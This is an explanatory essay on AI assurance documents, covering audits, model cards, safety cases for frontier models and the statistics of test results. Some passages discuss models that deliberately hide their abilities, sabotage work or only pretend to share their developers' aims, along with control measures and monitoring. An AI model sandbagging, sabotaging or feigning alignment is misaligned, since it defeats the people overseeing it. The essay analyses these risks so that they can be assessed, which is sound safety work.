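# The role of documentation in AI assurance and certification

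## What AI assurance is and what its documents are

AI assurance is the practice of measuring and evaluating an AI system and communicating the result, so that people who did not build the system can judge how far to trust it. The word "assurance" comes from accountancy, where an auditor examines a company's books and signs an opinion for investors. AI assurance ranges from a bank's checks on a mortgage model to a laboratory's tests of whether its newest model could help someone make a weapon. Nearly all of it produces a document, such as an audit report or a certificate.

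This leaves it unclear whether the product of assurance is the report an assessor gives the client or the finding in it, for example that a system turns down women more often than men. Either can exist without the other. An engineer can hear of the fault and fix it before anyone writes a report, and a company can publish a polished report on tests that were too weak to find the fault.

### Measuring, evaluating and communicating

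The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide for organisations new to the subject, splits the work into measuring, evaluating and communicating. To measure is to gather data, in numbers or in words, on how a system functions and whom it might affect in a given setting. To evaluate is to assess what those data imply about risk, for instance by holding them against a benchmark in a technical standard. To communicate is to put the findings in front of other people, inside the organisation or outside it, through reports, dashboards and perhaps, in time, certificates. That a scanner misses 4% of tumours is a measurement. Whether a clinic can live with 4% is a matter for evaluation, and the clinic can only weigh the figure if somebody passes it on. (AI researchers tend to say "evaluation" for the test itself, which in the British scheme belongs under measuring.)

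In this scheme, documents are both an output of communicating and an input to measuring, because an assessor often needs the design records and an account of how the organisation manages the system before any test makes sense. One party's output can also become another's input. For example, a hospital can use a developer's report on its model when it later assesses a product built on that model.

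How much an assessor relies on the input documents depends on what else the assessor may see. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a range of access, from a system's inner workings to only the relevant documentation. Assessing documents alone is reasonable enough for a company's procedures, since much of a procedure exists on paper, but much less so for a model's behaviour.

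*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes an audit for a company to run on its own AI products before launch, in five stages (scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection). Each stage produces documents, some written by the auditors and some by the engineers, which together form the audit report. Raji and colleagues warn that records are sometimes scattered across teams or missing when the auditor arrives. In some cases, the auditor can require the product team to write the missing records, or can write them instead.

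### Audit, conformity assessment and certification

People use words such as "audit" and "certification" loosely, which blurs the line between checking something and vouching for it. ISO and IEC, two bodies that publish international technical standards, set out the standard vocabulary in *Conformity assessment* (2020). Conformity assessment is the broad term for any demonstration that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified requirements. Testing determines a characteristic of the object by a set procedure. An audit gathers information and compares it with requirements fixed beforehand. The evidence is then reviewed, and a decision is made on whether it demonstrates conformity. If it does, the next step is attestation, which is the issuing of a statement saying so. Attestation is called certification when a third party does it, and declaration when the maker does it for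 its own product.

So a certificate comes at the end of the chain, and issuing it involves no measurement. ISO/IEC add that a statement of conformity is not by itself a legal guarantee. They also note that an assessment can have a negative outcome, in which case the assessor has learned something important but there is no certificate.

Who does an assessment matters as much as what it is called. A first-party assessment is done by whoever makes or supplies the object. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser, a consumer group or a regulator acting for the public. A third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest. A consultant who acts for the maker and under the maker's control still counts as first-party, even if they work for an outside firm.

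Assurance is wider than all of these, because an assessor can look for unforeseen risks without a list of requirements to check against. The UK government takes a stricter view in one place, "without standards we have advice, not assurance", which, taken literally, would rule out much current AI testing. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that certification bodies already use, covers an organisation's system for managing AI. A company that meets it has shown that it runs its AI work in an orderly way, but not how any particular model behaves. Other schemes cover the product more directly. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the American accountants' institute and an AI insurance company have launched a certification based on an independent review of the business risk in AI systems and agents.

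### The kinds of document

The model card has the best-documented origin. Makers of electronic components have long shipped them with datasheets showing how each part performs under test, but trained AI models usually came with very little documentation. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition failed to detect her own face, and she and others later showed that such systems erred far more often on darker-skinned women. These errors came to light only after companies had put the systems to use. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each model with a record of one to two pages. The record has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. It reports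 test results for each group and for combinations of groups, since a good average can hide a bad result for some of them. In the paper's sample card for a smile detector, the share of "smiling" verdicts that were wrong was much higher for older men than for any other group. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues hoped that readers of the cards would range from engineers to the people affected by a model's decisions.

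A system card serves the same purpose for a whole product, including the safeguards around the model. The cards that leading developers now publish are much longer than two pages.

A safety case is a document that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The developer or operator writes it for whoever must approve that use, such as a regulator or the company's own leadership.

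A safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer tells its staff and the public which risks it tests for, at what thresholds, and what it will do when a model crosses one. A risk report is a periodic document in which the developer presents its argument about the risks its current models pose, for readers inside the company and often outside it.

The assessor writes an audit report for the client, and sometimes for a regulator or the public, setting out the scope of the work, the method, and the findings against stated criteria. The maker compiles a technical file of design descriptions, test records and risk analyses and keeps it ready for the authorities; the public seldom sees it. Some of these documents are voluntary and others are required by law.

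Most templates for AI documentation are meant for a narrower readership than Mitchell and her colleagues had in mind. *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 published proposals, mainly for documenting datasets and models. Developers made up 61% of the intended audiences, compliance officers 13% and end users 11%. These figures describe templates, not documents in use, but the skew towards developers matters. A document written for colleagues can leave out a lot because they can ask about what is missing, whereas an outsider has only the document.

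### One audit from raw counts to published summary

A hypothetical example shows how a test becomes a document. A retailer uses a tool that reads job applications and selects people for interview, and it hires an outside auditor to find out whether the tool treats men and women alike. The auditor does the calculations that the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection requires for such tools in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

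| Post | Men selected / applied | Women selected / applied | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales assistant | 160 / 400 (40%) | 280 / 700 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Branch manager | 240 / 600 (40%) | 60 / 300 (20%) | 0.50 |
| All posts | 400 / 1,000 (40%) | 340 / 1,000 (34%) | 0.85 |

The counts used in the audit's calculations do not show whether the rejected applicants could have done the job, or which words in their applications affected the tool's output. The counts also leave out people who did not answer the question about sex. In the department's worked example, the tables cover about 2,570 people and exclude 250 whose sex or ethnicity is unknown. The audit must at least state how many people were excluded for this reason.

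The auditor next calculates each group's selection rate, which is the number selected divided by the number who applied, and its impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, here 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85. This overall ratio hides the disparity among branch managers. The tool selects women for manager posts at half the rate of men, but many women applied to be sales assistants, where the tool favours neither sex, and they raise the overall figure. The city's minimum calculations are broken down by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, but not by post, so an auditor who did only the minimum would report 0.85 and miss the 0.50. A ratio also doesn't show the size of the group. In another of the department's examples, one group has a ratio of 1.00 based on only four applicants, and a single person scoring differently would change that group's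 rate by 25 percentage points.

The auditor then compares the ratio with a threshold. The usual one in the United States is four-fifths, from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, and 0.85 clears it. But a report that says only "pass" omits two facts. With a thousand applicants of each sex, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.76 to 0.95, so the true value could well be below four-fifths. And if the tool selected both sexes at the same underlying rate, a gap of six percentage points would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred audits.

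The threshold is also a choice made outside the test, and it can be reversed. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the federal law on employment discrimination. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the federal commission behind the guidelines has since asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw them. Employers would still face liability for selection methods that disadvantage one group more than others, as a law firm points out in Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026). The retailer's ratio remains 0.85 throughout, but what it means for the retailer depends on these federal decisions. New York's department sets no pass mark and requires employers to have the audit and publish the results whatever the ratio.

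The last document is the summary on the retailer's website. It must give the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of people in unknown categories, and the number of applicants, rates and ratios for each group. A reader who knows some statistics could work out the confidence interval from these figures, but no reader could recover the branch managers from them. The figures also need not describe this retailer's applicants, because an employer that has never used the tool may rely on an audit of other employers' data.

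In a recruitment example from the UK government, by contrast, the auditor gets access to the company's systems as well as its data and finds that the model favours candidates from a certain area. This matters because an address can be a proxy for ethnicity. The auditor then helps the developers correct the model. A table of selection rates might have shown the effect of this fault, but would not have shown its cause.

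### Two views of what assurance delivers

On one view, the document is the product of assurance. A job applicant cannot rerun the audit, and a regulator cannot enforce a remark made in a meeting, so outsiders need a written claim that is specific enough to check and has somebody's name on it. Under New York's law, for example, an employer may not use the tool unless information about the audit is public, however good the audit was. Raji and colleagues report the same attitude in medicine, where they call audit trails "as important as the drug products and devices themselves". Writing can also improve the testing, because an empty row in a results table is embarrassing and pushes a team to run the missing test. Mitchell and colleagues compared two versions of a tool for spotting toxic comments, the first of which performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". They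 suggest that teams required to publish a card with every launch might catch such faults sooner.

On the other view, the document is a record, worth only as much as the tests behind it. Improving the retailer's summary would not have exposed the branch managers without a count by post. Mitchell and her colleagues concede much of this. They write that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its creator's integrity, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They also meant the card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the benefits outweigh the risks, so the decision comes before the document. Using an outside assessor does not guarantee reliable results. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warns that a badly built system of third-party assessment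 could do more to protect AI companies than people.

Both sides agree that a report is worthless if nobody ran the tests it describes, and that a finding does little good if nobody hears of it. They disagree about which failure is more common. If assurance mostly fails because outsiders cannot see or check the claims, then fuller and better-argued documents should lead to better decisions. If it mostly fails because the tests miss what matters, careful documents will be written about poor tests, and readers will have trouble telling. On either view, tests can mislead, because a metric is a stand-in for something else. The retailer's 0.85, for example, was measured correctly but measured the wrong thing. Raji and her colleagues warn auditors against treating metrics as ends in themselves.

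## How a safety case connects evidence to a claim of safety

A safety case sets out the reasoning that leads from test results to a claim of safety. The retailer's auditor calculated a correct ratio, but nobody had to explain why that ratio was a good measure of fair treatment. The writer of a safety case does have to explain such choices. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a paper on the most capable general-purpose models, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) distinguish a safety case from a collection of useful information and from a checklist of good practice, because the developer must show why the information is enough.

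### Building a case step by step

Suppose a company wants to sell access to a small language model that answers customers' questions, and must show that the model cannot give serious help with cyberattacks. The invented safety case below greatly simplifies the one in *Safety case template for frontier AI* by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024). They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and at the government body now called the UK AI Security Institute.

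| Part of the case | The company's text | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim | The model cannot give serious help with cyberattacks | "Serious help" means lifting a person with no technical training to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice |
| Context | Customers reach the model only through the company's servers, for the next 12 months | Nobody steals the model |
| Hazards | A novice uses the model to find and exploit flaws in a utility's software, or to write phishing messages | The list includes the easiest routes to serious harm |
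| Sub-claim (one of several) | The model cannot lift a novice to apprentice level at finding flaws | The other sub-claims cover the other hazards |
| Claim about a test | The model solves far fewer practice tasks than apprentices do | The tasks resemble real work, and the testers got the best out of the model |
| Evidence | The model solved 6 of 60 tasks; apprentices averaged 24 | The scores are accurate |

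The team starts with a claim too vague to test and breaks it down into claims specific enough to test. The team describes the context early because it changes what they have to show. For example, a company could never withdraw a model that anyone could download. Goemans and colleagues describe each hazard as a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. They suggest testing the easiest combinations, since a model that cannot help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a hard one. This works for known kinds of attack. For new kinds, which nobody can test in advance, their template relies on monitoring after release and a procedure for taking the model offline.

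Most of the argument relies on two kinds of inference. In a decomposition, the team splits a broad claim into narrower ones, such as one for each hazard. In a substitution, it replaces a claim it cannot test with one it can. For example, the company cannot reasonably ask novices to attack a real utility, so it uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system.

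Every inference needs an assumption, which engineers call a side-claim, and the right-hand column lists most of them. An ordinary test report might contain only the last row, which says that the model solved 6 out of 60 tasks, and readers would have to take the rest on trust.

### Two ways of drawing the argument

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree. The claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) notation uses those three elements and attaches side-claims to the arguments. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six elements. Its goals, strategies and solutions correspond roughly to claims, arguments and evidence, and it has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers find it easier to read.

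GSN came out of a project at the University of York. According to REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a case study from the UK's national assessment of university research, the York team first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of arguments directly to industrial safety cases. Industrial users needed to show their reasoning at several levels of detail, so the team combined Toulmin's ideas with methods for breaking down engineering goals. Tim Kelly, who presented the notation in a 2003 paper, complained that engineers often communicate their safety arguments poorly. A diagram helps them communicate an argument but does little to improve its quality, because the company could draw the same diagram even if the test supporting it were worthless.

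### Looking for what would break it

In ordinary practice, the sub-claims in a safety case often only suggest the claim above them. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes that the sub-claims and side-claims together should entail that claim, meaning that it must be true if they all are. This moves uncertainty out of the reasoning and into a side-claim, where a reviewer can see and dispute it, but it doesn't make anyone more certain about the model. If the team cannot yet close a gap, it adds a side-claim that amounts to "something missing here" and leaves it unsupported as a reminder.

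The team first builds the positive case, then looks for defeaters, and finally decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log of the model finding a serious flaw in real software. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a bug in the scoring program. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is sound.

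Suppose a reviewer of the invented case raises an undercutting objection. The testers typed plain questions into the model and gave it no tools, whereas an attacker would connect it to a web browser and a program for running code, and let it make many attempts. The score of 6 out of 60 is correct, but it may be a poor measure of what the model could do for an attacker. Evaluators call this problem under-elicitation.

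The company has to answer the objection with new tests. Its testers have to give the model tools, train it on worked solutions to similar tasks, and refine the set-up until further rounds bring almost no improvement. The model's score rises from 6 to 11. The claim still holds because the company had set its alarm line at 18, leaving a margin below the apprentices' average of 24. The company adds the objection and the new results to the safety case.

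Today's tests cannot rule out that somebody will find a much better way of building agents next spring. The company records this as a residual doubt, names the manager who accepts it, and promises to repeat the tests every three months.

Bloomfield and Rushby call a case indefeasible when the team has dealt with or knowingly accepted every doubt it knows of, and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. The second condition is hard to apply because the team cannot know how many doubts it has missed. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend searching harder for them. For example, a separate team can write a countercase, which argues that the top-level claim is false and needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

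A team can also search for defeaters just for show. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which would include an easy doubt that a team raises only to dismiss it. Such doubts are a problem for a proposal described in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024), which measures confidence as the share of raised defeaters that have been resolved. A team that had resolved nine of ten defeaters could raise its score from 90% to 99% by adding and resolving ninety trivial ones, even though the tenth was still unresolved.

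### How much a failed test is worth

It is natural to ask how probable the claim is now that the model has failed the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest first comparing two other probabilities: how likely the result would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose that an incapable model would fail the plain test with probability 0.95, since it might occasionally get lucky. A capable model would still fail with probability 0.4, because the testers did so little to bring out its abilities. The likelihood ratio is then

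0.95 / 0.4 ≈ 2.4.

If the company was 80% confident before the test that the model was incapable, its odds were 4 to 1. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 2.375 gives 9.5 to 1, or about 90%. Counting models gives the same answer. Of 100 models like this one, 80 are incapable, and 76 of those fail the test, as do 8 of the 20 capable models. So 76 of the 84 models that fail are incapable, which is about 90%.

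The first round of tests raises confidence from 80% to 90%, but 8 of the 20 dangerous models still get through. If a capable model would fail the second round, with tools and training, only one time in twenty, the ratio is 19 and only one dangerous model gets through. Confidence then rises from 80% to almost 99%, although the claim and the diagram have not changed.

The starting figure also matters. A sceptic who began at 50% and read the report on the plain test would end at about 70%. The company also cannot reach 99% by repeating the plain test, because a model that failed the first time because it lacked tools will fail again for the same reason. Barrett and colleagues explain that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone, but unsurprising if the claim is true.

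Evidence can look strong without supporting a claim. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss takes the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and its probability if the claim is false, and divides their difference by their sum. The result is 0.41 for the plain test, 0.90 for the better one, and zero when the evidence is equally likely either way. In their example, engineers need to show that an automatic checker judges test results correctly. They offer its good record on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed. A checker that was wrong about the new requirements would have had the same good record, so the record is no evidence that the checker is right about them.

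In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend using actual numbers like the 0.4, and are content with "low", "medium" and "high". They value having to ask whether a capable model could have produced the same result. Writing the case can lead a team to that question, but answering it takes another experiment. The company could get a rough answer by giving its plain test to models it already knows are capable.

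### From one test to the whole case

A real case has many such steps, and doubt accumulates across them. Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a seven-part fragment of the cyber case. If the top claim needs all seven parts to be true, and they are independent, confidence in the claim is the product of the seven confidences. To reach 95% overall, each part needs 99.3%. If each had the 90% of the plain test, the product would be 48%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts and does not need independence, gives nearly the same requirement, since seven doubts of 0.7% make about 5%. Barrett and colleagues note that confidence might improve if several different lines of evidence supported one claim.

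Even 95% confidence in a safety case's argument may be much too low. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example objective, in which an AI system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Suppose a developer's argument for that figure deserves 95% confidence, and the true risk is one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is then about one in 20,000, or 500 times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical threshold because they think one would suggest a rigour that the field doesn't yet have.

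Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway raised a more general doubt in a report for NASA (2016) and in later work. They took 12 proposals for calculating confidence in such arguments, changed the inputs in each proposal's own examples, and showed that every method could give implausible results. They concluded that the methods "require further validation" before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence conservatively, and only for arguments that have already passed a check of their logic. But they accept that the final figure means little by itself, and recommend using it to compare versions of a case or to find a case's weakest part.

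Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 safety case practitioners, who mostly relied on review by colleagues, searches for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), and checklists. Thirteen had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view.

Barrett and colleagues also tried getting estimates from a panel of AI "experts", made up of 50 instances of a small OpenAI model from 2024 playing different professional roles. The panel estimated a 62% to 73% probability that each of seven defeaters in the cyber template would hold, and 19% for the eighth, that a model deliberately hides its abilities. Repeated runs gave similar figures, so the method is reproducible, but agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence that the estimates are right. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour, and percentages from 50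 simulated experts could easily have that effect on a busy executive.

### The argument for using safety cases in frontier AI

The invented case is an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the simplest of four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop a model that could otherwise cause one, that a model able to cause one is trustworthy enough not to, or that a credible AI adviser judges the model safe. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on the later arguments in this list as models improved, and the inability argument has become less convincing for the strongest models. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about work at the AI company Anthropic, Bowman (2025) called the inability argument "pretty dubious" for simple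 forms of sabotage when nobody monitors the model.

Supporters value safety cases mainly because they put the reasoning in the open. A report on compliance with a safety framework shows that a model is below the developer's threshold. Buhl and colleagues point out that a safety case must also show why models below that threshold are safe enough, a question that a company can otherwise leave unanswered for years. Supporters also like that developers can use whatever evidence suits their system, which matters because AI test methods quickly become outdated.

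Bowman's talk offers some evidence that the writing itself is useful. Over about six months, his team collected information from hundreds of people for a 60-page report on whether the model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage work in ways that lead to catastrophe. They had planned three independent arguments, based on the model's limited capability, its good intentions and the company's controls. None was strong enough alone, so they argued separately about nine routes to disaster, drawing on a few dozen smaller claims. While looking for support for a step in an argument, they found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of those routes. This is a company's account of its own work, but the problem was a real fault in its systems.

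The other main attraction of a safety case is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to assume that a system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing arguments that it is safe. A company that tests very little can satisfy a regulator who asks only whether anyone has found a danger, but its safety case would lack evidence. This works only when somebody can refuse a bad case, because a company that writes, reviews and approves its own case can decide how much proof is enough. Kelly was describing a shift in European regulation, where authorities have the power to refuse.

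Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in the industries that have long used them. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but people who produce safety cases for a living have a stake in that judgment.

### Does arguing for safety bias the people who do it?

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), is the best-known critic of safety cases. She worries about confirmation bias, because people whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. As Clymer and colleagues summarise her objection, the people making the argument leave out important threats, and the evaluators may not notice the gaps because a reader who follows somebody's argument tends to see the system as that person does. Barrett and colleagues connect this to research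 on motivated reasoning, which distinguishes people who want an accurate answer from people who want a particular one. A developer with a product to launch is likely to want a particular one.

Writing a safety case also takes time. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it, and cites the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft.

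In defence of safety cases, Ladkin (2014) asked in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, why the engineers who approve civil aircraft do not suffer badly from the same bias if it is such a problem. Another message on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that assessors work in much the same way with or without safety cases, and that its author sees no systematic bias. These impressions come from experienced people and suggest that the format makes less difference than Leveson fears. But it is hard for people to notice this kind of bias in themselves, and neither message compares what assessors missed with and without safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, dismiss some of the criticisms, such as the idea that engineers only ever write the case at the end of development, but they accept that the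 risk of confirmation bias is credible.

Most of the proposed remedies assign somebody to argue that the system is unsafe. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, and that the regulator read it alongside the safety case, as in a trial. Bloomfield and Rushby's countercase follows the same idea. This seems right to the extent that the problem is motive. In the invented case, a reviewer raised the under-elicitation defeater. The testers had no reason to look for it, and without the reviewer the company would have released the model based on the plain test.

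Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks developers should not make the safety case their main public document. In the group's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he predicts that writing one will harm the judgement of a company's researchers, because they must argue that a model is safe even though the company would very likely proceed if they failed. He wants developers to gather all the significant evidence about risk in a report instead, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with staff, and to have outsiders without a financial interest review it. The report would not need to reach a conclusion about the level of risk.

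Greenblatt himself gives the best objection, which is that companies can hide evidence of danger or avoid looking for it. If the evidence is thin, a report that finds no compelling signs of risk sounds like permission to go ahead, whereas a failed safety case sounds like a reason to stop. He agrees that the burden should fall on developers, but expects that in practice they would write bad safety cases and that nobody would do much about it. He would still let them include a safety case in the risk report, for others to criticise. The disagreement is therefore smaller than his title suggests, and much of what remains is about how companies and governments will behave.

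A reader replied to Greenblatt that changing the name of the document would hardly change what people put in it. Anthropic's experience partly supports this. The company called its document a risk report, partly because "safety case" implies a rigour that AI safety hasn't reached, yet Bowman describes it as a document about why the company thinks the risk is very low. A second team at Anthropic, with access to the same information, wrote a critique. If the report avoided the bias that Greenblatt fears, the second team's work was probably a bigger reason than the title. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of the name by giving two groups the same evidence, asking one for a safety case and the other for a risk report, and counting the problems that each group misses.

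### Cases built after the system

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who write from within the field that developed safety cases, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the practice. In established practice, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design. They list the hazards, change the design to remove the ones they can, reduce the others, and have a responsible person accept the remaining risk. They keep the case up to date until the system is retired. According to Feakins and colleagues, AI safety cases are mostly written after development and amount to saying that the developer tested the model and could not find a problem. They contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the argument.

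The description is largely fair. Clymer and colleagues say they focus on deployment decisions. The cyber template contains no argument about how the developer chose the training data or trained the model. It covers the period after release better, since it requires monitoring and procedures for revising the case and handling emergencies.

Feakins and colleagues also criticize the template for supporting its claim about new kinds of attack with evidence alone, and no argument to connect the two. When Barrett and colleagues had earlier filled in that part of the tree, they had to add the claim that the company would detect an attack, revise its case and take the model offline, in that order and without delay. Goemans and colleagues had already noted that a company would be reluctant to shut down its product. That doubt now applies to a specific step in the argument, because managers under pressure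 might not follow the emergency procedure in time.

Clymer and Buhl and their colleagues recommend safety cases for AI partly because safety-critical industries use them. This reasoning assumes that those industries have useful techniques that will transfer to AI. Feakins and colleagues cite the gap between the two practices and argue that the appeal to other industries fails if AI developers do not transfer the techniques.

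This is a good argument against relying on the reputation of safety cases in other industries. A drug trial without a control group cannot rely on the reputation of drug trials. But in its strict form the argument applies only if no relevant techniques carry over, and Feakins and colleagues themselves find that every AI paper they surveyed draws on some. The argument needs a weaker form, in which the precedent counts for less the more of the method developers leave out. Applying this version requires knowing which parts of the method make other industries safer, and the evidence that Buhl and colleagues describe is too limited to show that. AI safety cases lack the most important part if the safety benefit comes mainly from early work on design, but they may have kept it if the benefit comes mainly from having to defend one's reasoning to a sceptical reader.

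The other reasons for using safety cases do not depend on precedent. The reviewer's objection in the invented case and the discovery about file permissions at Anthropic would be just as good if no nuclear plant had ever had a safety case. So Feakins and colleagues have shown that AI developers cannot cite the record of aviation or nuclear power as support for their own documents, but they have not shown, and do not say, that the documents are useless.

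The alternative is a GSN case covering two hazards: a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and a model that helps someone make weapons of mass destruction. For each, it sets out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. For weapons, a developer might filter the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards, and record the remaining risk. The example is only a sketch, with evidence from published research on various systems, but it includes ways to control a hazard as well as measure it. It cannot give AI developers an aircraft engineer's understanding of their materials. An engineer can calculate the load on a wing before it is built, whereas a developer who has carefully filtered the training data must still test the finished model to find out whether the filtering worked.

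## What test results can and cannot show

If documents are only records, most of the value of assurance lies in the tests, so it matters how much even a passed test can establish. Suppose a company asks a customer-service model 3,000 questions designed to make it reveal private data, and it never does.

### How much a clean record establishes

Let p be the chance that the model fails on any one question. If the trials are independent and p is the same in each, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty:

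(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials the limit is 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million similar questions. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. A single failure in the 3,000 would raise the limit only to about 0.16%, so a perfect record differs less from a nearly perfect one than it seems to. The rule also assumes that every failure is noticed. If an automatic grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

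Two papers from 1993 concluded that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered software that must fail no more than once in a billion hours, a figure used for an airliner's most critical systems. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and the rule of three requires a failure-free test three times as long. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how well a record without failures predicts future reliability. If an observer starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and the software then runs for a time t without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time s without failing is t/(t + s). It therefore has an even chance of lasting another period as long as the test. By the same formula, after 3,000 clean answers, the customer-service model has about a 0.3% chance of giving a million more in a row.

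AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run many copies of a model at once. They can test it on millions of short questions if a program can grade the answers. Running copies in parallel helps much less with rare disasters. By the same rule, a developer would need 30 million years of operation without a disaster to support Buhl and colleagues' example objective of a one-in-ten-million chance per year. Thirty million copies running for a year would be enough, but running that many would amount to releasing the model.

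### Why use differs from the trials

The calculation assumed the trials were independent. In practice, 3,000 trials might be 300 questions asked ten times each. If the model's failures depend entirely on the question, the repeats add nothing and the limit is 1%, ten times the calculated figure. Failures in use also come in clusters, because once somebody posts a phrasing that gets round a model's safeguards, thousands of others can copy it.

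The calculation also assumed that p is the same in the test and in use. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether 17 text models would disclose that they were AI systems when asked directly. The disclosure rate ranged from 8% to 92%. The phrasing of the question explained 26% to 37% of the variance in responses, and the choice of model explained only 10% to 18%. A tester who wrote every question in one style could therefore get a precise figure that applies only to that style.

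Test results can also depend on how the tester reaches the model. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) presents evidence that the same model can respond differently to the same prompt when it arrives through a user's logged-in account rather than with no history. Benchmarks usually send prompts with no history, while most customers use logged-in accounts. Attackers deliberately make use differ from testing by searching for the questions on which the model is most likely to fail.

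### One model, several scores

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. They scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, but averaged 86% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated tries and across the variants.

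Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. But the choice of measure matters far more for weaker models. One of them succeeded at least once on nearly every family but consistently on only 19%.

All of these figures are correct. A company whose customers can press "try again" might reasonably care about the 100%, while one that lets a model pay invoices unattended should care about the 86%. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. The exam therefore concentrates on known weak spots, and the 86% is not a success rate for easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. An executive who saw only the score could not know any of this, and might well reject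 a model that reads invoices perfectly.

The choice of prompts can reverse an audit's result. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, had a small open model write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, and measured how often it used stereotyped words. They took 5% as the rate at which a typical audit would flag a problem. The model's rate was above 5% for all four groups when it continued a story, and below 5% for all four when it wrote a personnel memo. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the model because one chose stories and the other chose memos, even if both calculated the rate correctly.

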